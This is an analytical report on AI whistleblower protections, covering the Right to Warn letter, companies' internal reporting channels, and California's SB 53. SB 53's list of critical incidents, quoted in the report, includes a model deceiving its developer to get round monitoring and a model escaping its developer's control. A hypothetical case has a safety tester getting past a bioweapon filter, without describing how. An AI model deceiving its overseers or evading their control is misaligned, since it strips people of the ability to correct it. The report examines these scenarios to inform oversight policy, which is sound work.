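Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the letter was a serious error. He agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form. But in posts that Zvi reprinted, he argued that the signatories were in effect asking for "carte blanche to make disclosures at will". He also argued that publishing an AI company's confidential information could be dangerous even when the employee meant well. He would have preferred a narrower request to protect discussion of risk that doesn't reveal confidential material.

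Achiam's objection is unfair to the system the signatories wanted, in which an employee would first have to try the anonymous process. It better describes what they asked for in June 2024, when they thought no adequate process existed yet. An employee then had nothing to try first, and the only safeguard was her own judgement about what she needed to reveal. The objection also applies to the third principle, at least as Saunders read it, because that principle would let staff publish confidential facts that are not trade secrets without trying another route first. A company that objects to leaks therefore has reason to object to the third principle as well as the fourth, although Zvi thought the first three should be uncontroversial.

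OpenAI told Android Authority that debate must not jeopardise the security of its technology, and that disclosures could reach "bad actors" who might misuse it and harm America's lead in AI (*AI insiders call for industry safety and whistleblower protection*, 2024). Saunders's Senate testimony shows why this is a serious concern. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Publishing the details before those weaknesses were fixed would have helped a thief, whereas the board or a competent government office could have used the same details to press the company to fix them.

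The distinction between trade secrets and other confidential information does not solve this. Saunders defines a trade secret in terms of the company's competitive advantage, and information can be very dangerous to the public without affecting that at all. Instructions for getting past a company's access controls would not help a rival build a model, and neither would prompts that make a model explain how to produce a pathogen. The letter's only safeguard for such material is that employees should not release it unnecessarily. The signatories could have ruled out publishing details that would help an attacker. They would have given up little, because an employee can usually say that a danger exists without explaining how to exploit it, as Saunders did in the Senate.

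Achiam also worried about trust between colleagues. He wrote that company leaders had long permitted and even supported public discussion of AGI risks, on the understanding that nobody would share confidential information. If safety staff reserved the right to share it, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Safety staff would then know less about upcoming launches and have less chance of changing them.

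Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues included her in launch discussions knowing that she might delay or stop the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable and did not want to go ahead if there was a serious concern. That answers only part of Achiam's worry, since Askell was describing objections she made inside the company. But the letter does not seem to have shut its signers out of the industry. AIWI reports that Nanda still leads a team at Google DeepMind and that Saunders and Ziegler now work at Anthropic. An employer might feel differently about someone who had leaked information.

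Zvi thought the fourth principle went too far, though not as far as Achiam claimed. He doubted that any promise not to retaliate would be credible and expected the threat of leaks to do a lot of damage. He thought an employee who sees a grave enough danger should break the rules and accept the consequences. But he distinguished dismissal from loss of equity and from a lawsuit, and thought it highly reasonable to ask companies at least not to sue or blacklist people for sounding the alarm. That would probably have been a better request, because the risk of dismissal would still give employees a strong reason not to leak carelessly, without the threat of ruinous damages that could silence even someone who was right.

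### How the companies responded

In a statement that day, OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It pointed to the anonymous hotline it had opened in April and to its new Safety and Security Committee, which included board members and company safety leaders. It did not commit to the four principles. Google declined to comment. AIWI's history of the case lists partial changes at OpenAI and Anthropic, but no company that adopted all four principles.

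Companies moved furthest on the first principle, though OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to drop their non-disparagement agreements shortly before the letter appeared. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, scores them on whether they rule out using such agreements to block safety whistleblowing. According to AIWI, Anthropic received 10 out of 10 in the January 2026 edition, OpenAI and Google received 7, and Meta and xAI received 0.

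OpenAI's hotline met only part of the second principle. Describing its revised policy, OpenAI (2026) said that its own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and that some issues may also go to the board's audit committee. Employees may also report to government agencies, but the hotline does not send their concerns to an independent organisation.

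The same policy is incompatible with the fourth principle. OpenAI still prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, citing national security, except where the law protects the disclosure. The policy could be compatible with the third principle, depending on how broadly OpenAI interprets "trade secrets". Staff could talk about a skipped test if the term covers only information that would help a competitor copy its models, but not if it covers anything the company has not published.

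The letter had more influence on legislators. California put some of the letter's ideas into law in 2025. That December, a coalition of whistleblower groups cited the Right to Warn letter in Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter urging Congress not to override state laws on AI.

By 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were also more willing to discuss AI risk under their own names. Zvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Achiam and several of OpenAI's leaders signed an open letter in July about being able to slow the pace of AI development. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about AI. Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees, including Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, publicly backed some of what he said.

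In 2024, by contrast, no current OpenAI employee signed the Right to Warn letter by name. But the statements of 2026 were mostly opinions about AI in general, which Achiam had said staff were always free to express. OpenAI itself had also said that the world might need to pace AI development. The statements are therefore weak evidence that an employee could reveal a skipped safety test and keep her job.

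## The companies' own reporting channels

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have told outsiders that they have a whistleblowing policy, but only OpenAI has published a general one. These policies can cover more than the law does. OpenAI, for instance, invites reports of any risk of harm from its technology, even if nobody has broken a rule. But AIWI warns that an internal policy usually gives employees no rights they can enforce in court, because American technology companies typically employ staff at will.

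### Five policies compared

Anthropic publishes its policy on breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous AI capabilities. Its separate policy on lawbreaking and other misconduct is unpublished. Google publishes a code of conduct that covers reporting, and Meta's code refers to a fuller whistleblower policy that outsiders cannot read. xAI does not publish its policy, explaining in the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025) that it "only applies to xAI employees".

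The OpenAI column in the table below comes mainly from the company's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The other columns draw on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the survey answers in the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), and AIWI's reading of Anthropic's policy as first published. Much of the information in those other columns is therefore the companies' own description of documents that outsiders cannot check.

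| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | Only the RSP policy | Only Google's code of conduct | Only a code of conduct | No |
| Who may report? | Staff, interns and contractors; in the EU, also former staff | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners | Current and former staff, contractors, suppliers | Current and former staff, contractors, suppliers | Employees |
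| What may they report? | Misconduct and any AI safety concern | RSP breaches; other misconduct under the unpublished policy | Lawbreaking, breaches of its safety framework, other safety concerns | Lawbreaking, breaches of its safety framework, other safety concerns | Lawbreaking |
| Who receives the report? | Compliance, which runs the hotline; also managers, HR and legal | For RSP breaches, the Responsible Scaling Officer by default | Ethics and compliance officers, legal, HR | For AI risks, a planned process ending with the Chief AI Officer and two others | Managers, HR, legal |
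| Is anonymity technically assured? | Yes, according to OpenAI | Yes, through an outside firm's platform | Yes, according to Google | It allows anonymous reports; safeguards unclear | It allows anonymous reports but specifies no safeguards |
| Does the board or an outside body see it? | The board may, if Compliance escalates | No separate channel for complaints about executives | Staff may report to a board member or an outside party | Neither has a stated role in the planned process | Neither, unless the employee goes to the authorities |
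| What does it promise on retaliation? | A ban, with discipline up to dismissal | A ban, with penalties | A ban that lists dismissal, blacklisting and lawsuits | A ban | A general promise that names no forbidden acts |

xAI's policy is clearly the weakest. An engineer there who discovered that managers had skipped a voluntary safety test would have nothing to report under it, because skipping the test was legal.

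Anthropic's staff can also raise concerns outside the RSP channel. The company's *Voluntary Commitments* describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. In February 2026 the company added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which could help someone who is worried but not ready to accuse a colleague.

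### An anonymous report at OpenAI

OpenAI has published its procedure in the most detail. Suppose the engineer who discovered the skipped test works there in 2026, and the company's Preparedness Framework called for that test.

OpenAI prefers that employees raise problems in ordinary work discussions, but they may use its hotline, the Integrity Line, at any time. They can report orally or in writing without giving their names. OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify them, and it can send them questions through the hotline while they stay anonymous.

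The Compliance team manages the hotline and must first work out what kind of report it has received. The policy treats intentional violations of OpenAI's AI safety policies as misconduct, but it also lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as an example of an AI safety concern, which OpenAI handles quite differently. The engineer's report could fit either description, and she may not know whether the managers broke the rules on purpose.

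If Compliance treats the report as an allegation of misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator, who gathers documents and interviews the people involved. Serious allegations may also go to the board's audit committee. The engineer gets an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances.

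Even this process has weak points. OpenAI may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague, and a person who wants to stay anonymous has good reason to be vague. At the end of the investigation, the investigator takes the findings to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome". OpenAI does not explain what happens if that manager approved the decision to skip the test.

If Compliance treats the report as an AI safety concern, it does not open a formal investigation. It consults experts on the subject to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may then pass the concern to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Or it may conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have already made.

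The report is most likely to stop there. Suppose two senior executives agreed to skip the test because an earlier version of the model had passed it. Compliance could find that the right people had made the decision and close the matter, even if the decision was bad. The engineer could make a strong argument that nobody has enough information about an untested model. But she would have to persuade Compliance, and the policy gives her no right to take the concern to the board herself. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff can report to a board member, but the contacts listed in its policy do not include one.

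OpenAI promises to tell the employee when the review of her concern is over but sets no deadline for the review, although California's SB 53 requires monthly updates for some reports. OpenAI also warns that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's "complete satisfaction", and its policy includes no right of appeal.

An OpenAI employee can go to a government agency at any stage without telling the company, and the company's policy points staff to the California Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. But OpenAI lists media leaks as a form of misconduct, and its policy mentions protection for public disclosure only in the appendix for the European Union, where the law requires such protection in limited circumstances.

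If managers worked out who she was, OpenAI's ban on retaliation would cover dismissal and subtler treatment, such as isolating her from colleagues. It does not cover "honest feedback or performance management". That exception is reasonable, since a report should not excuse poor work, but managers could also use it as a pretext for retaliation.

### The campaign for published policies

In July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign at a National Whistleblower Day event in Washington. Its launch text, *Call on AI companies*, asked companies for their whistleblowing policies and regular reports on how well their whistleblowing systems worked. Of the six companies the campaign targeted, only OpenAI had published its policy, and AIWI (2025) noted that it had done so only after the scandal over its exit agreements.

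Anthropic has since published its RSP policy, and OpenAI revised its own in January 2026. It is hard to say how much credit the campaign deserves. Rocket Drew, a reporter at The Information, pointed out in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that California and the European Union had also included whistleblower protections in their AI laws. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that he welcomed Anthropic's decision to publish without direct pressure from regulators or a scandal.

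No company has met the campaign's other demand. The Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies in its 2026 index 0 out of 10 for measuring the effectiveness of their whistleblowing systems, which would include counting reports, outcomes and cases of retaliation. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already publish annual whistleblowing statistics. Such figures would be more useful than another published policy, because a company can have excellent rules for a hotline that nobody trusts.

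AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' policies. It designed a survey with Coventry University to study the problem and invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer questions about what stops people from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. Every question is optional, including the one about where the respondent works. To keep out impostors, the survey includes trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer.

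AIWI has promised a report but gave no sample size or results when it described the survey, so "many" remains vague. Any results should also be read with caution, since people with a grievance have more reason to take part. AIWI does not intend to use the survey to rank companies. Its privacy promises could also be clearer. It tells respondents that it collects no metadata, then says it monitors metadata on how they complete the survey to catch fake answers.

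### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, most of them from international standards and the EU's whistleblower directive. It grouped the points under five headings and averaged the results. It relied on what the companies had published and their answers to its survey, and gave a company 0 on any point for which it had no information. The table compares the July 2026 scores with the overall scores from the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

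| | Overall, late 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Channels and access | Protection | Investigation | Checks on the system | AI safety provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between xAI and the others is too large to be an accident of scoring, but the order of the top three means very little. OpenAI got 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy explicitly offers it. A 10 there would raise its average to about 5.6, level with Google. OpenAI also got full marks for acknowledging reports and giving feedback on time, although its deadlines apply only to misconduct. Zeros on those two points would lower its average by 0.8.

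The scoring method can also favor companies that don't publish their policies. In late 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI told the institute that they fully protected staff who went to outsiders, such as journalists, after internal channels had failed. In 2026 the institute gave Anthropic 0 and OpenAI 5 on this point after reading their published policies. Google, which had published no such policy, got 10, based largely on what it had told the institute.

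Meta's improvement may also be partly due to the method. Meta answered the survey in 2026 but not in 2025, so the institute had information where it had previously given zeros. Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, also counts against it. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote her memoir or disparage the company, and she faces $50,000 in fines for each breach. Meta says she violated a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. Her memoir is not a report about AI safety, but Meta employees who are thinking of making one will have noticed the fines. The Future of Life Institute therefore urged Meta to bring its culture into line with its policy.

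### Independent support groups

An employee who distrusts the internal channel, or wants advice before using it, can turn to an outside group. AIWI accepts messages through Signal and Proton Mail, which encrypt them so that only the sender and recipient can read them, and through a form on Tor, a network that hides where a message came from. These tools protect her better on her own phone or computer, since her employer may monitor a work device.

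AIWI also runs a service called Third Opinion, which puts insiders' questions to independent experts. Without naming her company or describing its model, the engineer could ask whether a developer can safely skip a biological weapons test after small changes to a model. If the expert said this was common and sensible, she might drop the matter; otherwise, she would have a much better argument to take to Compliance. But if she keeps her question general to avoid revealing secrets, the answer may not be specific enough to settle her case.

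Psst, a nonprofit for technology workers, lets people store information in an encrypted "digital safe". Its lawyers can look for others who have raised similar concerns, so that nobody has to come forward alone. The Signals Network gives whistleblowers legal advice, psychological support and help with personal safety, which matter most after an employee has spoken out and may have lost their job.

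None of these groups can order a company to test its model or reinstate an employee. Contacting them does not release an employee from her confidentiality agreement, so she should speak to a lawyer before sharing any documents.

### The case for reporting inside, and the conflict of interest

Companies have good reasons to want concerns raised internally. A manager who learns of a skipped test can delay the launch that afternoon, while a government office might need weeks to understand the complaint. Colleagues also have more context for evaluating safety concerns, which OpenAI calls a "high context endeavor". For example, they may know that another team ran a test that an engineer thinks never happened. A report that stays inside the company also does not reveal its secrets to outsiders.

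OpenAI's decision not to treat every safety concern as an investigation makes sense for similar reasons. Researchers constantly disagree about risk, and most disagreements involve no wrongdoing. If each one led to interviews and a search for someone to blame, they would probably argue less openly.

The main objection is that the person who receives a report may be responsible for the problem. Under Meta's planned process, reports about catastrophic risk would go to its Chief AI Officer, who may have approved the release in question. At Anthropic, reports of RSP breaches go by default to the officer in charge of the RSP. Transformer made the same criticism of OpenAI before the 2026 revision, because OpenAI's channels ran through the legal team that would defend the company against a complaint. OpenAI has since told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing staff can investigate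 senior management and hire outside experts without approval. This is a safeguard, but those staff still work for the company, and OpenAI promises a check for conflicts of interest only in misconduct cases.

It is harder to say how often internal channels fail. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This does not show that internal reporting is more dangerous than external reporting, because over 90% of all whistleblowers may report internally. According to its announcement, AIWI has also collected 6 named and 16 anonymous cases of AI insiders who raised concerns. AIWI found that in most of its cases people had raised the concern internally first, and that external reports usually came after internal reporting had failed. But such a collection would leave out companies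 that fixed a problem quietly.

Saunders proposes that outsiders receive each report at the same time as the board. This would deal with the conflict of interest without slowing managers down, but companies would have to trust more outsiders with confidential information. None of the five companies has described such a system.

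## California's SB 53

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has forbidden frontier developers to punish certain employees for warning the government that an AI model could cause a catastrophe, even if the company has broken no rule. The largest developers must give those employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The act also turned many voluntary safety practices into legal duties, so all employees, not just these, now have more violations to report.

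### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco first tried to protect AI whistleblowers in 2024 with SB 1047, a much broader bill that would have required safety protocols and outside audits for the largest models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on the bill, opens with a passage from the Right to Warn letter, which had appeared two weeks before the hearing. The final text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have let employees report an unreasonable risk of critical harm "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law".

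Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, quotes much of his veto message. He objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. The quoted passages contain no objection to the whistleblower clauses.

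By March 2025, Wiener's next bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), contained only whistleblower clauses and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025) called it a slimmed-down version of SB 1047. In June, an expert group that Newsom had convened after the veto published its report on frontier AI. The group suggested that legislators consider protecting reports of legal conduct as well as lawbreaking, perhaps with a good-faith standard.

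According to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), an Assembly committee approved an expanded version of the bill in July that would have made large developers publish safety protocols and pay for third-party audits. Lawmakers later dropped the audits and much of the whistleblower protection. Amendments in early September removed coverage for contractors, advisers and officers, and gave only staff with safety duties the new right to report dangers.

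Because of these changes, the bill went back to committee on 11 September. CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), shows that each side could call two witnesses, for two minutes each. The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 the next day, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September.

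| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 in March 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report a danger? | Employees and officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk | The same groups | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What danger? | An unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model | A risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
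| What misconduct? | Breach of the bill's safety rules | False or misleading statements about managing such risks | Breach of any of the act's transparency rules |
| Which outside recipients? | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | Attorney General or federal authorities | Attorney General or a federal authority |
| Could the public see the report? | Yes, if the state chose to release it | Not addressed | Exempt from public records requests |

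The final version is broader than the March version in two ways. It halves the threshold for deaths and injuries, and it gives employees a longer list of violations to report. But it includes only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, while the March version included any cyberattack that did enough damage.

### Supporters and opponents of the clauses

The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. Anthropic also supported the bill, and its letter to the committee listed "clear whistleblower protections" among the bill's requirements. LawAI observed that such protections had been less controversial than one might expect, even among industry figures who usually oppose regulation.

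The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed SB 53's whistleblower protections. In a joint letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, they argued that a special whistleblower law for a single industry would cause confusion. They said that California already protected reports of illegal conduct and that illegality was a clear standard. They considered "specific and substantial danger" subjective, particularly in research, where people may disagree about what counts as a risk.

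The new standard does take more judgement to apply, as its critics said, but existing law was not enough. They cited California's statute on unsafe working conditions, which covers only dangers in the workplace, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 federal law that protects reports of fraud and breaches of SEC rules. A company can release a dangerous model without committing fraud or breaking those rules. The standard's wording was not new either, since Illinois and the federal government already used very similar phrases in their own whistleblower laws.

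It is unclear who asked for the September amendments. Sunny Gandhi of Encode told the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. He defended the result as a balance, because protecting more people might lead to more unfair use of the law. The newsroom's *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that Wiener said he could not recall the details of the changes and that his office declined to name those involved. The office confirmed that Wiener had talked with TechNet and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance", but this is not evidence that either asked for the narrowing.

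The act protects reports to managers and government offices. A contractor who reports confidentially to the Attorney General puts a company's secrets at no more risk than an employee who does the same. Gandhi's argument would be stronger if the act also protected leaks to the press.

### The whistleblower sections

The whistleblower rules are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the California Labor Code. They apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Outsiders often cannot tell who meets the computing threshold, because companies seldom publish how much computing they use. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers,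 and only OpenAI as a large one. Anthropic, however, had described itself as one of the developers the bill would govern.

Section 1107, as published by FindLaw, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

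SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes some risks, including those from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form and those from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share value does not count towards the $1 billion threshold for property damage.

**Covered employee.** The right to report such a risk belongs to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

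- Someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, without authorisation, and this leads to death, injury or property damage.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

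It is uncertain how many people this covers, and a court may have to decide. LawAI points out that anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for the first kind of incident, so a broad reading could cover a substantial share of a company's staff. A narrow reading might cover only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophes.

Under section 1107.1, a covered employee may report information that she has reasonable cause to believe shows a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or any breach of the act's transparency rules. She may report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

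"The Attorney General" in SB 53 means California's, although Luskin, a Princeton researcher, found it unclear whether the term referred to the state or federal office. This is evident because the act lets covered employees use the state Attorney General's whistleblower hotline and requires the Attorney General to report annually to the state legislature on their disclosures. It is less clear whether a member of Congress could be a "federal authority."

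A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report protected by SB 53. It also may not enter into a contract that prevents the employee from reporting a violation of law under section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower statute. The developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either through a permanent workplace notice, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or through a yearly written notice that each employee acknowledges.

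Large frontier developers must run a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports from covered employees. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this process. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. This improves on a policy like OpenAI's, under which Compliance can close a safety concern without telling the board.

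If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the company's action, the company must justify that action by clear and convincing evidence. California already applied this burden of proof to ordinary whistleblower cases. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her lawyers' fees.

An employee who sues under SB 53 can ask for an injunction, a court order that could, for example, return her to her job while the case continues. She only has to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in effect during an appeal.

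### Employees outside the safety team

Summaries of SB 53 disagree about what it does for employees who are not "covered employees" under the act. The San Francisco Public Press described the law as protecting only employees in a narrow safety role. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, says employers must notify "all employees" of their rights, but the act requires this only for covered employees. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, write that all employees may report violations of the act, but only some may report a catastrophic risk itself.

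Ganz and Koch are right that section 1102.5 already protected any employee who reported a violation of law, and that SB 53 added new legal requirements whose violation employees can report. The enacted version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and to comply with it. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results before it releases a new frontier model.

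All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

Any employee with reasonable cause to believe that her company has breached one of these duties can therefore report it under section 1102.5. A clause in SB 53 expressly preserves this right for "employees who are not covered employees." Luskin took the clause as an admission that the act leaves out many AI employees, which is true only of the right to report dangers.

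The law can protect employees before anyone is hurt, though the Public Press also claimed that it usually protects them only after a safety problem has led to injury or death. That claim confuses two parts of the statute. Most critical safety incidents do involve actual harm, but section 1107 uses the term to define which employees are covered. Those employees may report a danger or a violation, and a danger exists before it causes harm. When the newspaper asked Wiener about this, he said he thought the law applied "before or after" harm occurs. The newspaper's claim does hold for an employee who reports that the company failed to disclose an incident, because she will usually have to wait until the incident has done harm.

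### Three test cases

In a hypothetical case, a large frontier developer in San Francisco runs tests in 2026 showing that its new model can guide an amateur through growing and releasing a dangerous virus. The company adds a filter to block such requests, but an employee who assesses biological risk gets past it in an afternoon. Executives release the model anyway. They have not broken the law, because their published framework leaves the decision to them and they describe the test results accurately.

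The assessor writes to the Attorney General, and the company fires her ten days later. She is a covered employee because assessing these risks is her job, and the Attorney General is a permitted recipient. An outbreak could easily kill more than 50 people in a single incident. Her test results and her own success with the filter should give her reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial. She has a strong claim and a good chance of getting an early injunction.

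The company could still argue that the model only repeats what is in textbooks, which the definition excludes, so the assessor would want evidence that the model adds something a textbook does not. The company could also argue that the risk is too small to be "material". Suppose the assessor estimates a 2% chance of an attack that is expected to kill 5,000 people. The number of deaths is far above the threshold, but the act does not say how likely they must be. A judge might reasonably consider this risk material, since it is equivalent to 100 expected deaths.

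An engineer outside the safety team writes the same letter, and the company fires him too. He maintains the software that schedules training runs, and he read the test results in an internal document. He is probably not a covered employee, so section 1107.1 does not protect his report of a danger. Section 1102.5 does not protect him either, because he has no violation to report. He might argue that he helps keep the model's weights secure, which would make him a covered employee on LawAI's broad reading. If he won that argument, he could report the biological danger as well, because section 1107.1 does not limit covered employees to reporting the risks they personally work on.

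The result changes if the company's framework promised that outside experts would test the filter before release and the company skipped the test. Failing to comply with its own framework violates California law, so section 1102.5 protects the engineer's letter. The engineer who reported a skipped test in 2024 had no such claim, but she would have one now if her employer were a large frontier developer and its framework required the test.

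An employee's protection under SB 53 depends on how the employer drafted its frontier AI framework. Employees have more potential violations to report if the framework makes precise promises than if it reserves every decision for executives. This gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks. The act limits that incentive somewhat by requiring the framework to cover ten specified subjects and requiring companies to publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days.

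The engineer should also be careful about how much technical detail he includes, because section 1102.5 has an exception for trade secrets. He can invoke the federal immunity in response. Section 1107.1 has no such exception, which is another advantage for the assessor.

**The assessor tells a journalist.** The facts are the same, but she gives her results to a newspaper instead of the Attorney General. Neither section protects this, so the company may fire her and may try to enforce her confidentiality agreement. The result would be the same if she had first written to the Attorney General and heard nothing for six months.

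If she did both, the company would probably say that it fired her for talking to the newspaper. It would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and an article full of confidential test results would help it do so. Whether SB 53 could help any of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 also depends on their duties, what they reported and to whom.

### The Right to Warn letter and the statute

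The Right to Warn signatories had asked companies to commit voluntarily to four principles. SB 53 made some of those commitments compulsory, mostly ones from the second principle.

| What the letter asked for | What SB 53 provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements that ban criticism over risk, and no use of vested equity to punish it | A ban on contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting to managers or the government | Any right to criticise the company in public |
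| A verifiably anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation | An anonymous internal channel at large developers, with quarterly reports to directors; a separate right to go to the Attorney General | An independent organisation, and any way to verify the anonymity |
| Freedom to raise concerns with the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected | Nothing | The whole principle |
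| No retaliation for publishing confidential information after other processes have failed | Nothing | The whole principle |

SB 53 would not have prevented the OpenAI exit agreements of 2024. A company can still ask departing staff never to criticise it, as long as the agreement leaves them free to make protected reports. If a company cancelled a current employee's equity because she had written to the Attorney General, a court might well call that retaliation, but the act mentions equity only to exclude its loss from the definition of property damage.

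SB 53 went further than the letter in one respect, because employees can enforce the statute in court, whereas a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient.

### Criticisms and replies

Most of the criticism concerns the people SB 53 leaves out, such as contractors who test a model's safety and may find a danger before any employee does. Ganz and Koch think outside evaluators are best placed to oversee a model because they do not share the company's conflicts of interest. Yet a non-disclosure agreement can stop an evaluator from telling a regulator, or even the company's own board, about a catastrophic risk that managers have ignored. LawAI adds that the European Union's directive also protects whistleblowers' relatives, which could matter in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

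The best defence of the limit, also from LawAI, is that people whose job is to assess catastrophic risks are likely to make better-informed reports. This is a weak reason to exclude an engineer who has misread a document, because the reasonable-cause standard already deals with unfounded reports. It does not justify excluding an outside expert whom the company hired to find these risks.

The threshold is also unusually high. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, calls it arbitrary and difficult to prove. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, while New York protects reports of significant harm to even one person. LawAI is also concerned about the words "single incident", because a model could contribute to hundreds of deaths in separate places without causing 50 in any one incident. A cyberattack that a person directs with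 a model's help does not count, however large.

The act requires only reasonable cause to believe that the risk exists, so an employee does not have to prove that the damage will happen. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, therefore overstated the difficulty when she said an employee would need a "crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause so much damage. The exact casualty threshold is also unlikely to matter much in the cases the act is aimed at, since a biological weapon that could kill 49 people could usually kill 51. The single-incident rule and the exclusion of human-directed attacks are more serious defects because they leave whole types of harm uncovered.

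Luskin also objects to the exclusion of lawful federal activity. She cites atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful but still killed people. The exclusion could become important as AI companies do more work for the military. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, or where federal law pre-empts it.

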